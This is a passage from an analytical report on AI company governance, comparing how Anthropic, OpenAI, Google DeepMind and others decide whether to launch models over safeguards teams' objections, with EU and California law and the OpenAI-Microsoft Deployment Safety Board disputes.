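A model counts as "highly capable" here if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automated research. The remaining promises to delay don't apply to models below that level, however bad their classifiers are.

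The policy still includes one promise about classifiers. For models that could help a person with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic commits to keeping its protections at least as strong as ASL-3, with classifiers at least as robust as the original Constitutional Classifiers. A safeguards lead could cite this if the training team asked to switch the classifiers off. But version 3.4 has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, so the lead with the unfinished cyber classifier in the earlier example could not rely on such a promise.

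Anthropic said it made the change because of a collective action problem. It argued that if one careful company stops while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. A footnote in version 2.2 had already allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protections, and version 3.0 made that exception the general approach.

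Chris Painter, policy director at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, told *TIME* in February 2026 that he understood the change but worried about its effect. Without clear thresholds, he said, danger could grow gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm. The conditions that replaced the old promises require clear or strong evidence about what competitors are building and how well they protect it, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether those conditions apply.

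The collective action argument is more persuasive for long pauses in training than for short delays to a release. A company that stops training for a year may well lose its place at the frontier, while one that waits a month for a classifier loses a month of sales and some customers. Anthropic could have kept a firm promise to delay releases while dropping its promise to pause training. In Anthropic's defense, a pause rule that would make the company lose its lead gives everyone involved a reason to decide that the threshold hasn't been reached, and an honest report that the risk is high may be more useful than a distorted finding that it is low.

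Anthropic clarified in version 3.1, after readers asked, that it remains free to pause whenever it likes. But the old promise mattered because it applied even when the chief executive would rather not pause.

### Who approves what now

The main document under version 3.4 is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers all the company's released models and some internal ones. Staff experts draft it and other employees criticise it. The chief executive and the officer then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for deployment or development.

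Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each new model, but it publishes a separate risk analysis when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than those already analysed. The officer's duties still include approving relevant deployment decisions, but version 3.4 has no equivalent of the Safeguards Report, in which staff had to argue before a release that specific protections met a specific standard.

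Under version 2.2, the board and the Trust received the decision and the evidence before Anthropic went ahead. Under version 3.4, they receive both "promptly" after the chief executive and the officer have approved the Risk Report, so a director may learn of an objection too late to stop the launch.

There is only one case in which the policy requires anyone above the chief executive to agree before Anthropic goes ahead with a model. Anthropic may believe that AI systems like its own pose a high risk, but argue that releasing its model adds little risk because competitors' models already pose the same danger. If this argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report, so either can block the decision. Whether the argument's role is "major" is a matter of interpretation, and interpreting the policy is one of the officer's duties.

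Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to order an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the officer have already decided, so a critical review would come too late to delay a launch, though it might lead to a reversal or to better protections for the next model. Anthropic has said it will try to have the review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report.

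### The officer's other job

Anthropic announced in October 2024 that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, would take over as Responsible Scaling Officer from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. Version 3.4 of the policy does not name the officer, so it does not confirm whether Kaplan still holds the post. The policy does not bar a leader of the company's research from holding it.

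The advantage of the combination is that a chief science officer understands the test results, hears early about what a new model can do and has enough standing to contradict the chief executive. He would do well on information and authority, two of the four things Rosenbacke and colleagues think a person needs to stop something. He would do worse on independence, because he shares responsibility for the research that produces the models and, as a co-founder, has a great deal of money tied up in the company's success.

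Both people who must approve a launch might therefore be closer to the training team than to the safeguards team. If the officer led the safeguards team instead, the two approvers would represent the two sides of the dispute, but the officer would probably know less about the model and might find it harder to say no to a founder.

### How objections travel

Anthropic's procedure is better than OpenAI's at getting staff objections to directors. The chief executive and the officer must pass on the internal feedback along with the Risk Report, so the board and the Trust receive it without having to ask. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report, and all staff with ordinary clearance see a version with minimal redactions. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy was to show all of them the full report. The company narrowed access because, as it grew, some of the information had become too sensitive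 to share so widely.

The public sees less of the argument. Anthropic wrote that "our determination" was that its February 2026 model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross a threshold for automated AI research. It added that, as its last two system cards had acknowledged, ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgments than the company would like. This is candid about the evidence but doesn't show whether all the reviewers agreed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on how the company reviews models before staff use them and another in which Claude reviews the risk assessment. The policy does not require Anthropic to publish its human reviewers' objections.

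Staff who think the company has broken its policy can report it, anonymously if they wish. Under version 2.2, reports went to the officer, and staff had a way to reach the board about the officer's own conduct. Anthropic now offers a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the officer. Any complaint about the officer must go to at least one board member. The company promises to investigate promptly, protect the person from retaliation and update the board every quarter. If it confirms a violation that involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly. In February 2026 it added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

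This channel works best for clear breaches, such as a launch that the officer never approved. It is less useful to someone who thinks the officer approved a weak classifier, because a bad judgment may still comply with the policy. A report also does not pause the launch while Anthropic investigates.

### The delay of November 2026

Amodei has since used the freedom to pause. In an essay of 30 November 2026, he disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He described the delay as a precaution, not a response to an incident. Anthropic could extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

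This was a hold on training. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The two decisions are easy to confuse because delaying pretraining also delays the eventual launch. These reports did not attribute either decision to the officer, the board or the Trust.

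Nolan wrote that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from pretraining, reinforcement learning and the group that runs the models for users, to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were to follow. Twenty more engineers could help a safeguards lead with an unfinished classifier more than a formal right to object would, though the chief executive can move them back.

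In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argued that the industry should slow down. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. The delay is in some tension with the reasoning of version 3.0, because Anthropic slowed down alone, and Amodei called six weeks very substantial when American competitors are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, but one morning's trading is weak evidence of what a longer delay would cost.

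Anthropic is also trying out a fixed 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to improve future models. This hold is harder to argue away than one that ends when a classifier is good enough, because nobody has to judge whether a condition has been met. It restricts only the company's own research use, and it is shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggested for legislation.

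### Who can dismiss the chief executive

If the chief executive and the officer agree to launch against strong advice, the remaining check is the board, which can replace the chief executive. Anthropic's share listing in November 2026 made control of that board important. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company created five classes of common stock and offered only one for sale. The seven founders hold a special class that carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters.

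The founders elect three directors, and the Trust elects the other four and can remove them, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report that relays TechCrunch. The Trust's directors could therefore outvote the founders' and dismiss Amodei, which ordinary shareholders could not do. But the Trust does not fully control one of its four seats, which belongs to a "designated" director. If the Trust appoints that person, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the matter to a vote of Anthropic's employees.

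In late October one of the seven board seats was empty. It was one of the seats the Trust fills, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post about the arrangements before the listing. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three others, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, who chairs the board. Under the rules loops described, the chief executive broke ties, so while the seat stayed empty the Trust's directors could not have dismissed him without another director's vote, unless he had to abstain. Anthropic may have changed the tie rule when it listed its shares.

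Dismissing the chief executive is a slow and drastic way to settle a dispute about a classifier. The policy gives the Trust no power to stop an ordinary launch, so its directors would have to threaten the chief executive's job or persuade the board to order a delay. The legal power to dismiss someone also may not be enough. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalled that OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and that he was back four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Anthropic's employees could have a formal vote on one director, and they could also threaten to leave.

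## Google DeepMind and other companies, and what the law requires

OpenAI and Anthropic both name the people who make the go/no-go decision, but Google DeepMind, the part of Google that builds the Gemini models, does not. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), Google releases a model with dangerous capabilities only after "the appropriate governance function", which the document never identifies, has accepted the residual risk.

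### How a model passes through Google's framework

Google defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. They cover four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and the automation of AI research. In April 2026, Google added lower Tracked Capability Levels in some of these areas, for models that could do significant but not severe harm.

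Google would first test the capabilities of the model with the unfinished cyber classifier. If it concluded that the model had not reached any of the framework's capability levels, the risk would count as acceptable under the framework, and the safeguards team would have to raise its objection elsewhere. If the model had reached the critical level for cyberattacks, Google would build and test safeguards, assess the residual risk and support the assessment with a safety case. The unnamed governance function would then decide whether to accept the risk.

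A refusal blocks the release. An earlier version of the rule, described in Google DeepMind (2025), also allowed general release only if the governance body approved the safety case. Whether a refusal amounts to a launch veto depends on who can overrule it. Google mentions "escalation procedures", which in most companies pass a disputed decision up to someone more senior, but the framework doesn't specify who makes the final decision.

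The test for accepting the risk is also loose. Reviewers can consider how well the safeguards work, how widely Google will release the model, how often people have misused similar models, and whether a competitor already offers an equally capable model with weaker protections. OpenAI's policy also allows it to consider competitors, but OpenAI must then tell the public and stay more protective than they are. Google's framework has no such conditions. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis", so it matters more who does the analysis.

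### The three councils that Google used to name

Google was more specific in early 2025. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), a model that reached an alert threshold, an early warning that it might soon reach a critical level, needed a response plan. Corporate governance bodies "such as" three councils would review and approve the plan: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most kinds of work.)

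The words "such as" left Google free to use a different body. The list also ended in "and/or", so one council's approval might have been enough. If the AGI Safety Council had rejected a plan, nothing in the text would have stopped the training team from taking it to one of the others. The councils' approval applied to the plan for dealing with a risky model, which comes before the launch. For the launch itself, version 2.0 referred only to "the appropriate corporate governance body".

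The framework did not list the councils' members. In April 2025 Google DeepMind said that co-founder Shane Legg led the AGI Safety Council, and that its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council with Helen King. Legg and Ibrahim are senior enough to stop a launch if the company lets them, but they also help run the company that wants to launch the model.

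Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0*, published in September 2025, dropped all three names, the requirement for anyone to approve the response plan, and a sentence about pausing deployment or development until adequate safeguards were ready. In version 3.1, Google added a three-sentence section on governance. Google writes there that it has clearly defined and allocated responsibilities "across all levels of the organization", but it doesn't list any of them. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a mostly favorable outside commentary on the update, called this section thin.

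The later versions require approval for more launches than in early 2025, but they make it harder to tell who must give it. Version 2.0 required approval only for general release. Version 3.0 extended this to all external deployments, and to large internal ones for models that could speed up AI research. Version 3.1 relaxed this slightly by letting Google skip the full capability assessment for a small release to trusted testers if the governance function accepts the risk.

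### The Launch Review forum

According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, new models go to Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, "which approves model releases". Products built on those models go through separate reviews. The report also describes an AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet, which makes recommendations about long-term risks and opportunities.

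So the forum can block a model, while the council can only recommend. The forum is probably the "governance function" in the framework, though Google does not connect the two in either document. A safeguards lead's power depends on who sits on the forum and how it settles disagreements, and the report does not describe either. If the heads of training and safeguards are both members and the forum acts only by consensus, each has close to a veto. If the head of training chairs the forum and decides after hearing everyone's views, the safeguards lead can only recommend.

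Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an AFP report, said on 30 September that Google was withholding Gemini 4 Argon from the public for the time being and giving it only to a restricted group. This shows that Google will delay a general release of its most powerful model at some commercial cost, but not whether a safeguards team asked for the delay. A limited release is also an obvious compromise when the two teams disagree, because the training team gets its launch and the safeguards team gets more time before the public has access. The framework makes this compromise easier to approve, because Google counts small, private releases as less risky.

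A few weeks earlier, Google had moved some of the people who look for such risks out of DeepMind. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that an AI responsibility team of about 90 people would join Google's global affairs organisation, closer to the company's lobbying and policy work. Some staff feared that the team would lose independence and find it harder to spot risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reported that they also worried about losing access.

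After the move, people who no longer report to the laboratory's leaders may find it easier to criticise its models. But Rosenbacke and colleagues put information first among the things a person needs to stop something, and a team outside DeepMind may see a model later and know less about how it was trained. Global affairs also has its own reasons to want good news about Google's products. The loss of access seems the more serious problem, because greater independence can't help a reviewer stop a launch if they learn about a fault only afterwards.

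### Who decides at five other companies

Twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks by late 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores all twelve and quotes many of the passages on who decides. The table covers five of the companies, using the framework versions scored in that paper. The last column shows the paper's score for how well each company defines its go/no-go decisions.

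| Company | Who has a part in the decision | Operative words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | A leadership team | Meta stops development if safeguards fail and the model could "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | 75% |
| Microsoft | Designated senior executives | The framework is subject to "independent internal audit" | 75% |
| Amazon | Senior leaders, who receive any result above a critical threshold | "SVP for the model development team, the Chief Security Officer, and legal counsel" | 75% |
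| xAI, which makes Grok | Unclear | xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" | 10% |
| G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi | A board of four officers | "Frontier AI Governance Board" | 75% |

Amazon's list reveals the most about the two teams. The senior vice president in charge of building the model learns of a dangerous result at the same time as the security chief and the lawyers. They can all act on it, but the senior vice president has the most to lose from a delay. The quoted passage specifies who receives the report, but not whose view prevails.

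G42's board, by contrast, consists of its chief responsible AI officer, its head of responsible AI, its head of technology risk and its general counsel. Their titles suggest that none of them trains models. A safeguards lead would probably get a more sympathetic hearing there than at any of the other four companies. But G42 also sends its test results to an executive committee, which could presumably overrule the board.

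Meta's promise to stop covers only attacks that its model would "uniquely" enable, so it may not apply if another company's model already makes the same attack possible. xAI says only that it "may" order a shutdown, which leaves it free to do nothing. It also limits this option to risks that are "material and unjustifiable", so someone has to decide that a risk can't be justified before xAI can consider a shutdown.

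Two companies outside the table come closer to giving a particular group the power to stop a model. NVIDIA describes risk management teams with "the authority and expertise to intervene", which is the closest any of the quoted passages comes to describing a power held by a safeguards team. But NVIDIA doesn't spell out the teams' roles, and intervening could mean anything from asking questions to refusing a release. Naver, a South Korean internet company, gives the final decision to its board or the board's risk management committee. That would separate the decision from the executives who set the launch date, but also from the people who build classifiers.

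### What the scoring study measured

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the AI risk organisation SaferAI, drew on practices in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance to develop 65 weighted criteria for how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. They scored each company from 0% to 100% on every criterion, for 780 scores in all. A firm promise scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". One researcher made the initial assessment of governance, another made the initial assessment of everything else, and two more checked the results for consistency.

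Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Google DeepMind scored 20% overall but only 12% for governance, the third-lowest score in that category. The scores are low partly because the researchers compared a young industry with ones that have had decades of accidents to learn from. Their comparison between the companies is more useful. A company that copied the best governance rule already in use among the twelve would score 75% for governance, while the median was 20%, so most of them could improve a lot without inventing new rules.

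| What the researchers looked for | Highest score | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Named owners for each risk | Microsoft, 75% | Seven companies at 10% or below |
| An executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | Eight companies at 0% |
| A management committee for risk | G42, 90% | Nine companies at 0% |
| Someone able to challenge management | OpenAI, G42 and NVIDIA, 50% | Seven companies at 10% or below |
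| Rules for go/no-go decisions | Six companies, 75% | xAI and Cohere, 10% |

Only Microsoft, NVIDIA and Anthropic scored at least 50% for naming risk owners, the people who answer for managing particular risks. Anthropic also scored well for having an executive risk officer, a senior manager responsible for risk across the company, because it has a Responsible Scaling Officer. However, the researchers could not tell whether that officer belonged to the "first line", which makes decisions, or the "second line", which advises and challenges the decision-makers. Microsoft, G42 and Cohere each scored 25% for having someone in a similar role.

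The researchers concluded that for important steps such as pausing development, "it is not clear who has final decision or veto rights". This is consistent with the last row of the table, in which ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for their go/no-go rules, because a company can describe the steps of a launch decision quite well, and even name who approves it, without explaining what happens when a reviewer refuses. OpenAI states outright that its advisory group cannot hold up a decision, but most companies don't say whether their reviewers can.

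The scores don't measure how much power anyone has. OpenAI got 90% for having an advisory committee, even though the chief executive can decide without it. The researchers warn that they checked whether companies had made commitments, not how good those commitments were, and that a company may do more or less than it has written down. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third overall. G42's scores may still be right, but the company had help from people who knew what the researchers would look for.

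No company scored more than 10% for setting numerical targets for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore typical in not defining how well a classifier must perform to pass.

Some of the scores are out of date. The researchers assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, which it replaced in April. OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May and has since said it is rewriting its main policy. Google's new governance section probably wouldn't raise the company's score much, because the section doesn't name anyone.

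### The European code of practice

These frameworks began as voluntary promises, but the law now relies on them. The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. A company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice, under which it gives its framework to the European Commission's AI Office. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the same legal duties.

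Under Measure 4.2 of that chapter, a company goes ahead with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must first make them acceptable, for example by adding safeguards, and if necessary keep the model off the market, restrict it or withdraw it. But the company sets and applies its own criteria for what is acceptable, so a chief executive who overrules the safeguards team can comply by determining, with a written justification, that the risk is acceptable.

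Measure 8.1 requires the company to define who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that the process is sound. The company must spread these duties across the board, the executives and the operational teams. The code describes one arrangement that it presumes to be adequate, in which a board committee oversees risk and the executive who supports and monitors risk management, such as a chief risk officer, does not also run research or product development. Anthropic's choice of its chief science officer as Responsible Scaling Officer would not fit that description unless another executive did the monitoring. The code does not forbid combining the roles, because a company may use a different structure.

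Measure 8.2 requires that the people with these duties have adequate resources, including staff, money, computing power and access to information. This may help a safeguards team more than a formal title would. A lead who cannot test the final model because the training team is using all the computers can cite the company's signed commitment, although it doesn't let the lead refuse the launch.

### What the European Commission can stop

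The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No one inside the company can override such an order, but the company can challenge it in the EU's courts.

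The Commission does not license models, so a company can launch without its approval. A signatory normally gives the AI Office its report on a model's risks by the time the model goes on sale. An evaluation takes more time, so the public may have been using the model for weeks before it is finished. In practice, the Commission's power is mostly to reverse a launch. An order to withdraw a model would also apply only in the EU. The company could keep selling the model everywhere else, although a public finding by the Commission that it is unsafe would be awkward for the company in other markets.

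A safeguards lead can still use the Commission's power inside the company. An executive may dismiss the lead's opinion that a classifier is too weak. If the lead points out that the Commission could order the company to withdraw the model, the weak classifier becomes a business risk, and the company's lawyers have a reason to take the lead's side.

### California's SB 53

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that covers their internal governance practices and how they review risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. The law does not specify who makes that decision, so a company that leaves every launch decision to its chief executive complies as long as it publishes the framework and follows it.

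The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a violation of the company's own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that the law is still unclear about what counts as a violation. The rule may also discourage companies from making precise promises, because breaking them is easier to prove. A company that commits to blocking 95% of a fixed set of harmful requests and launches at 93% has clearly broken its commitment, but the attorney general would have much more to prove if the company had promised only "appropriate" safeguards. A million dollars is small compared with the cost of delaying a major model, so the publicity would probably hurt the company more than the fine.

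SB 53's protection for employees matters more to the safeguards team. It covers staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have good reason to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, the company may not retaliate against them for telling the authorities or a manager with power to investigate. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally and keep the company's officers and directors informed about the reports.

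A person who builds classifiers against cyberattacks would very likely qualify. An engineer on the training team who noticed the same weakness might not, if assessing risk isn't part of their job. The threshold is also high, so the scams or ordinary break-ins that a classifier misses could do a lot of damage without coming near it.

Neither law gives an internal team a launch veto. The European code requires the company to hold a launch when it judges the risk unacceptable, and SB 53 protects some of the people who may disagree with that judgment. California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, but the act gives the state no power to approve a model or order one off the market. If a safeguards lead reports a dangerous launch to the state, the law protects them from being fired for it, but the launch can still go ahead.

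## The OpenAI and Microsoft Deployment Safety Board, 2022 to 2023

Before any of these laws took effect, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that a Deployment Safety Board would have to approve model releases at both companies. The board is the closest known thing to a launch veto shared by two companies. According to former OpenAI insiders, Microsoft once tested a model without the board's approval, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, twice gave colleagues false information about what the board had approved or needed to approve.

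### What needed the board's approval

Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), dated 26 October, gives Microsoft's account of the arrangement. Microsoft and OpenAI had jointly defined capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or "downstream deployment", which presumably meant building it into a product such as the Bing search engine. Reviewers also tried to find out what the model could do. Microsoft wrote that the companies had set up the process in 2021 and had since used it on several models, including GPT-4.

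OpenAI described the board in its own statement for the same summit. The board dealt only with deployment, so it had no say in whether to train a model. It strongly emphasized adversarial testing, or red-teaming, and considered alignment, meaning whether the model does what its developers intend. GPT-4 was the first deployment to qualify for review.

OpenAI wrote that the board "approves decisions by either party to deploy models above a certain capability threshold", while Microsoft used the weaker word "review". If a launch needed the board's approval, the board could block it, and OpenAI's representatives might have been able to stop a Microsoft product. But neither company explained what would happen after a refusal, or whether the two chief executives could agree to override it, so OpenAI's description is not enough to call the board's power a launch veto.

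Neither company seems to have published the board's membership or voting rule, and both would affect how much protection the board offered. If each company had half the seats and approval took a majority, either could block the other. If the members were mostly product executives, a safeguards lead would have had to persuade them from outside the board. Lopatto (2026) reported that in a recorded deposition, Helen Toner, an OpenAI director until November 2023, compared making AI models to alchemy and described the safety board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

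A shared board has one clear advantage over an internal committee, which is that a chief executive can't dismiss or reassign the other company's representatives. But Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and wanted its models in many products, so both companies stood to gain from a launch. They still sometimes disagreed about timing. The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*, a June 2023 report relaying The Wall Street Journal, described OpenAI's warning that reducing GPT-4's inaccurate and strange answers might take time. Microsoft went ahead anyway. It is odd that OpenAI relied on a warning, which is only a recommendation, if it could have used the joint board to block the launch.

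### The test in India

In March 2025, Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey published an excerpt from her book about OpenAI. The excerpt, based on insider accounts, is the fullest description of the first two episodes. According to Windows Central's summary, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. One of OpenAI's independent directors heard about the test from an employee after a board meeting. Altman had attended the meeting but had not told the directors about the test.

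Summaries of Hagey's article differ on who was at fault. Windows Central presents the test as Microsoft's breach. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #12*, wrote that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to launch it and then failed to inform the directors. If Altman knew about the test beforehand, he let Microsoft skip a review that OpenAI had helped set up, but if he found out later, his failure was not telling the directors.

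Separate evidence indicates that Microsoft was running a troublesome chatbot in India at about that time. Fortune (2023) reported that a user there complained about the chatbot, Sydney, on 23 November 2022, months before it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor to the new Bing. The complaint doesn't establish which model the user was using, so the claim about GPT-4 still depends on Hagey's sources.

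In February 2023, before the question of the safety board had become public, Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models", and had used the lessons in the new Bing. Microsoft's account describes only how the testing began, so it does not rule out later use of GPT-4, though it sounds like a denial. Microsoft could have started with an older model in 2020 and switched to GPT-4 two years later, in which case both accounts would be true.

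Mowshowitz thinks the test had large effects, though a company might argue that a test like this is too small to count as a deployment. He reasons that the results entered the training data for later models and so plausibly changed all of them. This is speculative, but ending the test would not have undone any such effects.

### The GPT-4 features

According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's article, the second episode began in winter 2022, when Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the joint board had approved only one.

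The summaries include no reply from Altman on this point and don't show whether the other two features had already reached users. If they had, OpenAI had bypassed the safety board's review. If they were still waiting for approval, the review was working and Altman had misreported its progress. He might also have confused features staff had submitted with features the safety board had approved. But a director who believed him would have had no reason to ask about the two unapproved features, and asking was the directors' main way of checking on them.

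In May 2024, Toner gave a public account of why the directors had stopped believing Altman. She said they had learned about the release of ChatGPT on Twitter, according to *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. No one has reported that the ChatGPT launch breached the joint board's rules, but it shows that the directors could not count on hearing about a release in advance.

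### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

The third episode has the best evidence, because witnesses described it under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit over whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission. In 2023, while OpenAI was preparing GPT-4 Turbo, Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the safety board. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, and found that this was not his view. The jury watched her recorded testimony in May 2026. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she testified Altman's statement was false.

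| Person | Account of GPT-4 Turbo | How they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Mira Murati, chief technology officer | Altman misstated the legal department's view | She spoke to Altman and to Kwon |
| Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist and a director | Altman lied to Murati about Kwon's opinion | Murati told him and gave him screenshots |
| Tasha McCauley, a director | Altman was dishonest about the launch | Unclear, but she had received a memo from Sutskever |
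| Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer | Altman released the model without a safety review | He put this to an expert witness as an assumption |

Only Murati had first-hand knowledge. Sutskever's accusation came from her, and McCauley's may have too, so the three matching accusations are weaker evidence than three independent accounts would be. Murati also had a wider grievance. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* quoted her concern that Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite. Still, she was testifying about a conversation she had taken part in and had checked at the time.

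Whether OpenAI skipped the review is less certain. Molo assumed that Altman had released the model without one, according to The Mendocino Voice's (2026) report from the courtroom. AI Directory, a much weaker source, reported that Murati made sure the model went through the safety board anyway. If that is right, the model was reviewed because one executive, Murati, doubted what Altman had told her and asked about it.

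OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, challenged the evidence when she questioned Sutskever in October 2025. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he conceded that he had never spoken to Kwon about the matter and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the board or whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said. When Eddy asked whether he was sure that Kwon was general counsel at the time, he couldn't remember. Altman may have heard the opinion from a different lawyer, though nobody seems to have testified to that.

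Altman testified in May 2026, in a trial where witnesses had repeatedly discussed his trustworthiness. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that OpenAI argued the lawsuit was mainly Musk's attempt to undermine a competitor to his own AI company. That may fairly describe Musk's motives, but it doesn't address what Murati said.

### Getting past a gate without overruling it

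Mowshowitz thought the decision not to send GPT-4 Turbo to the safety board was "not crazy", but objected to the alleged lie about the lawyers. The decision is defensible because GPT-4 had already been reviewed. The companies' rule applied to models above a capability threshold, before a first release or a downstream deployment. Someone who wanted to ship could argue that Turbo was a cheaper form of the same model, though further training might have made the old test results out of date.

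Whoever decides whether a release counts as a new model also decides whether it gets reviewed. Suppose a safety board has an absolute right to refuse any new model, and the head of training calls the next release an update. If the legal department agrees, the board never receives the case. Nobody has overruled the board, and there is no written refusal for a director to find later. The chief executive can say that the rules didn't require a review, instead of having to take responsibility for overriding a refusal.

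Lawyers are also an awkward choice to decide whether a release needs review. They can judge whether an agreement between two companies requires one, but the safeguards team needs to know whether the model has changed enough to make the team's classifiers less reliable. A model could fall outside the agreement and still be dangerous. The simplest remedy is to let the reviewers decide what they review, as OpenAI later did with its Safety Advisory Group, though that group can only recommend. A company could also notify its directors of each exemption, with the reason, before the release goes ahead.

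### How the directors found out, and the dismissal of Altman

OpenAI's directors seem to have learned of these problems mostly through individuals who chose to speak up or investigate. An employee mentioned the India test, Toner found the discrepancy in the approvals, and Murati passed her evidence about GPT-4 Turbo to Sutskever. McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure needed its leaders to keep the board informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to The Mendocino Voice.

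Sutskever included the Turbo dispute in a 52-page memo for the three independent directors, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who had asked him to collect supporting screenshots. One section was titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would put a stop to the discussions. Sutskever wanted the board to dismiss Altman, which it did in November 2023.

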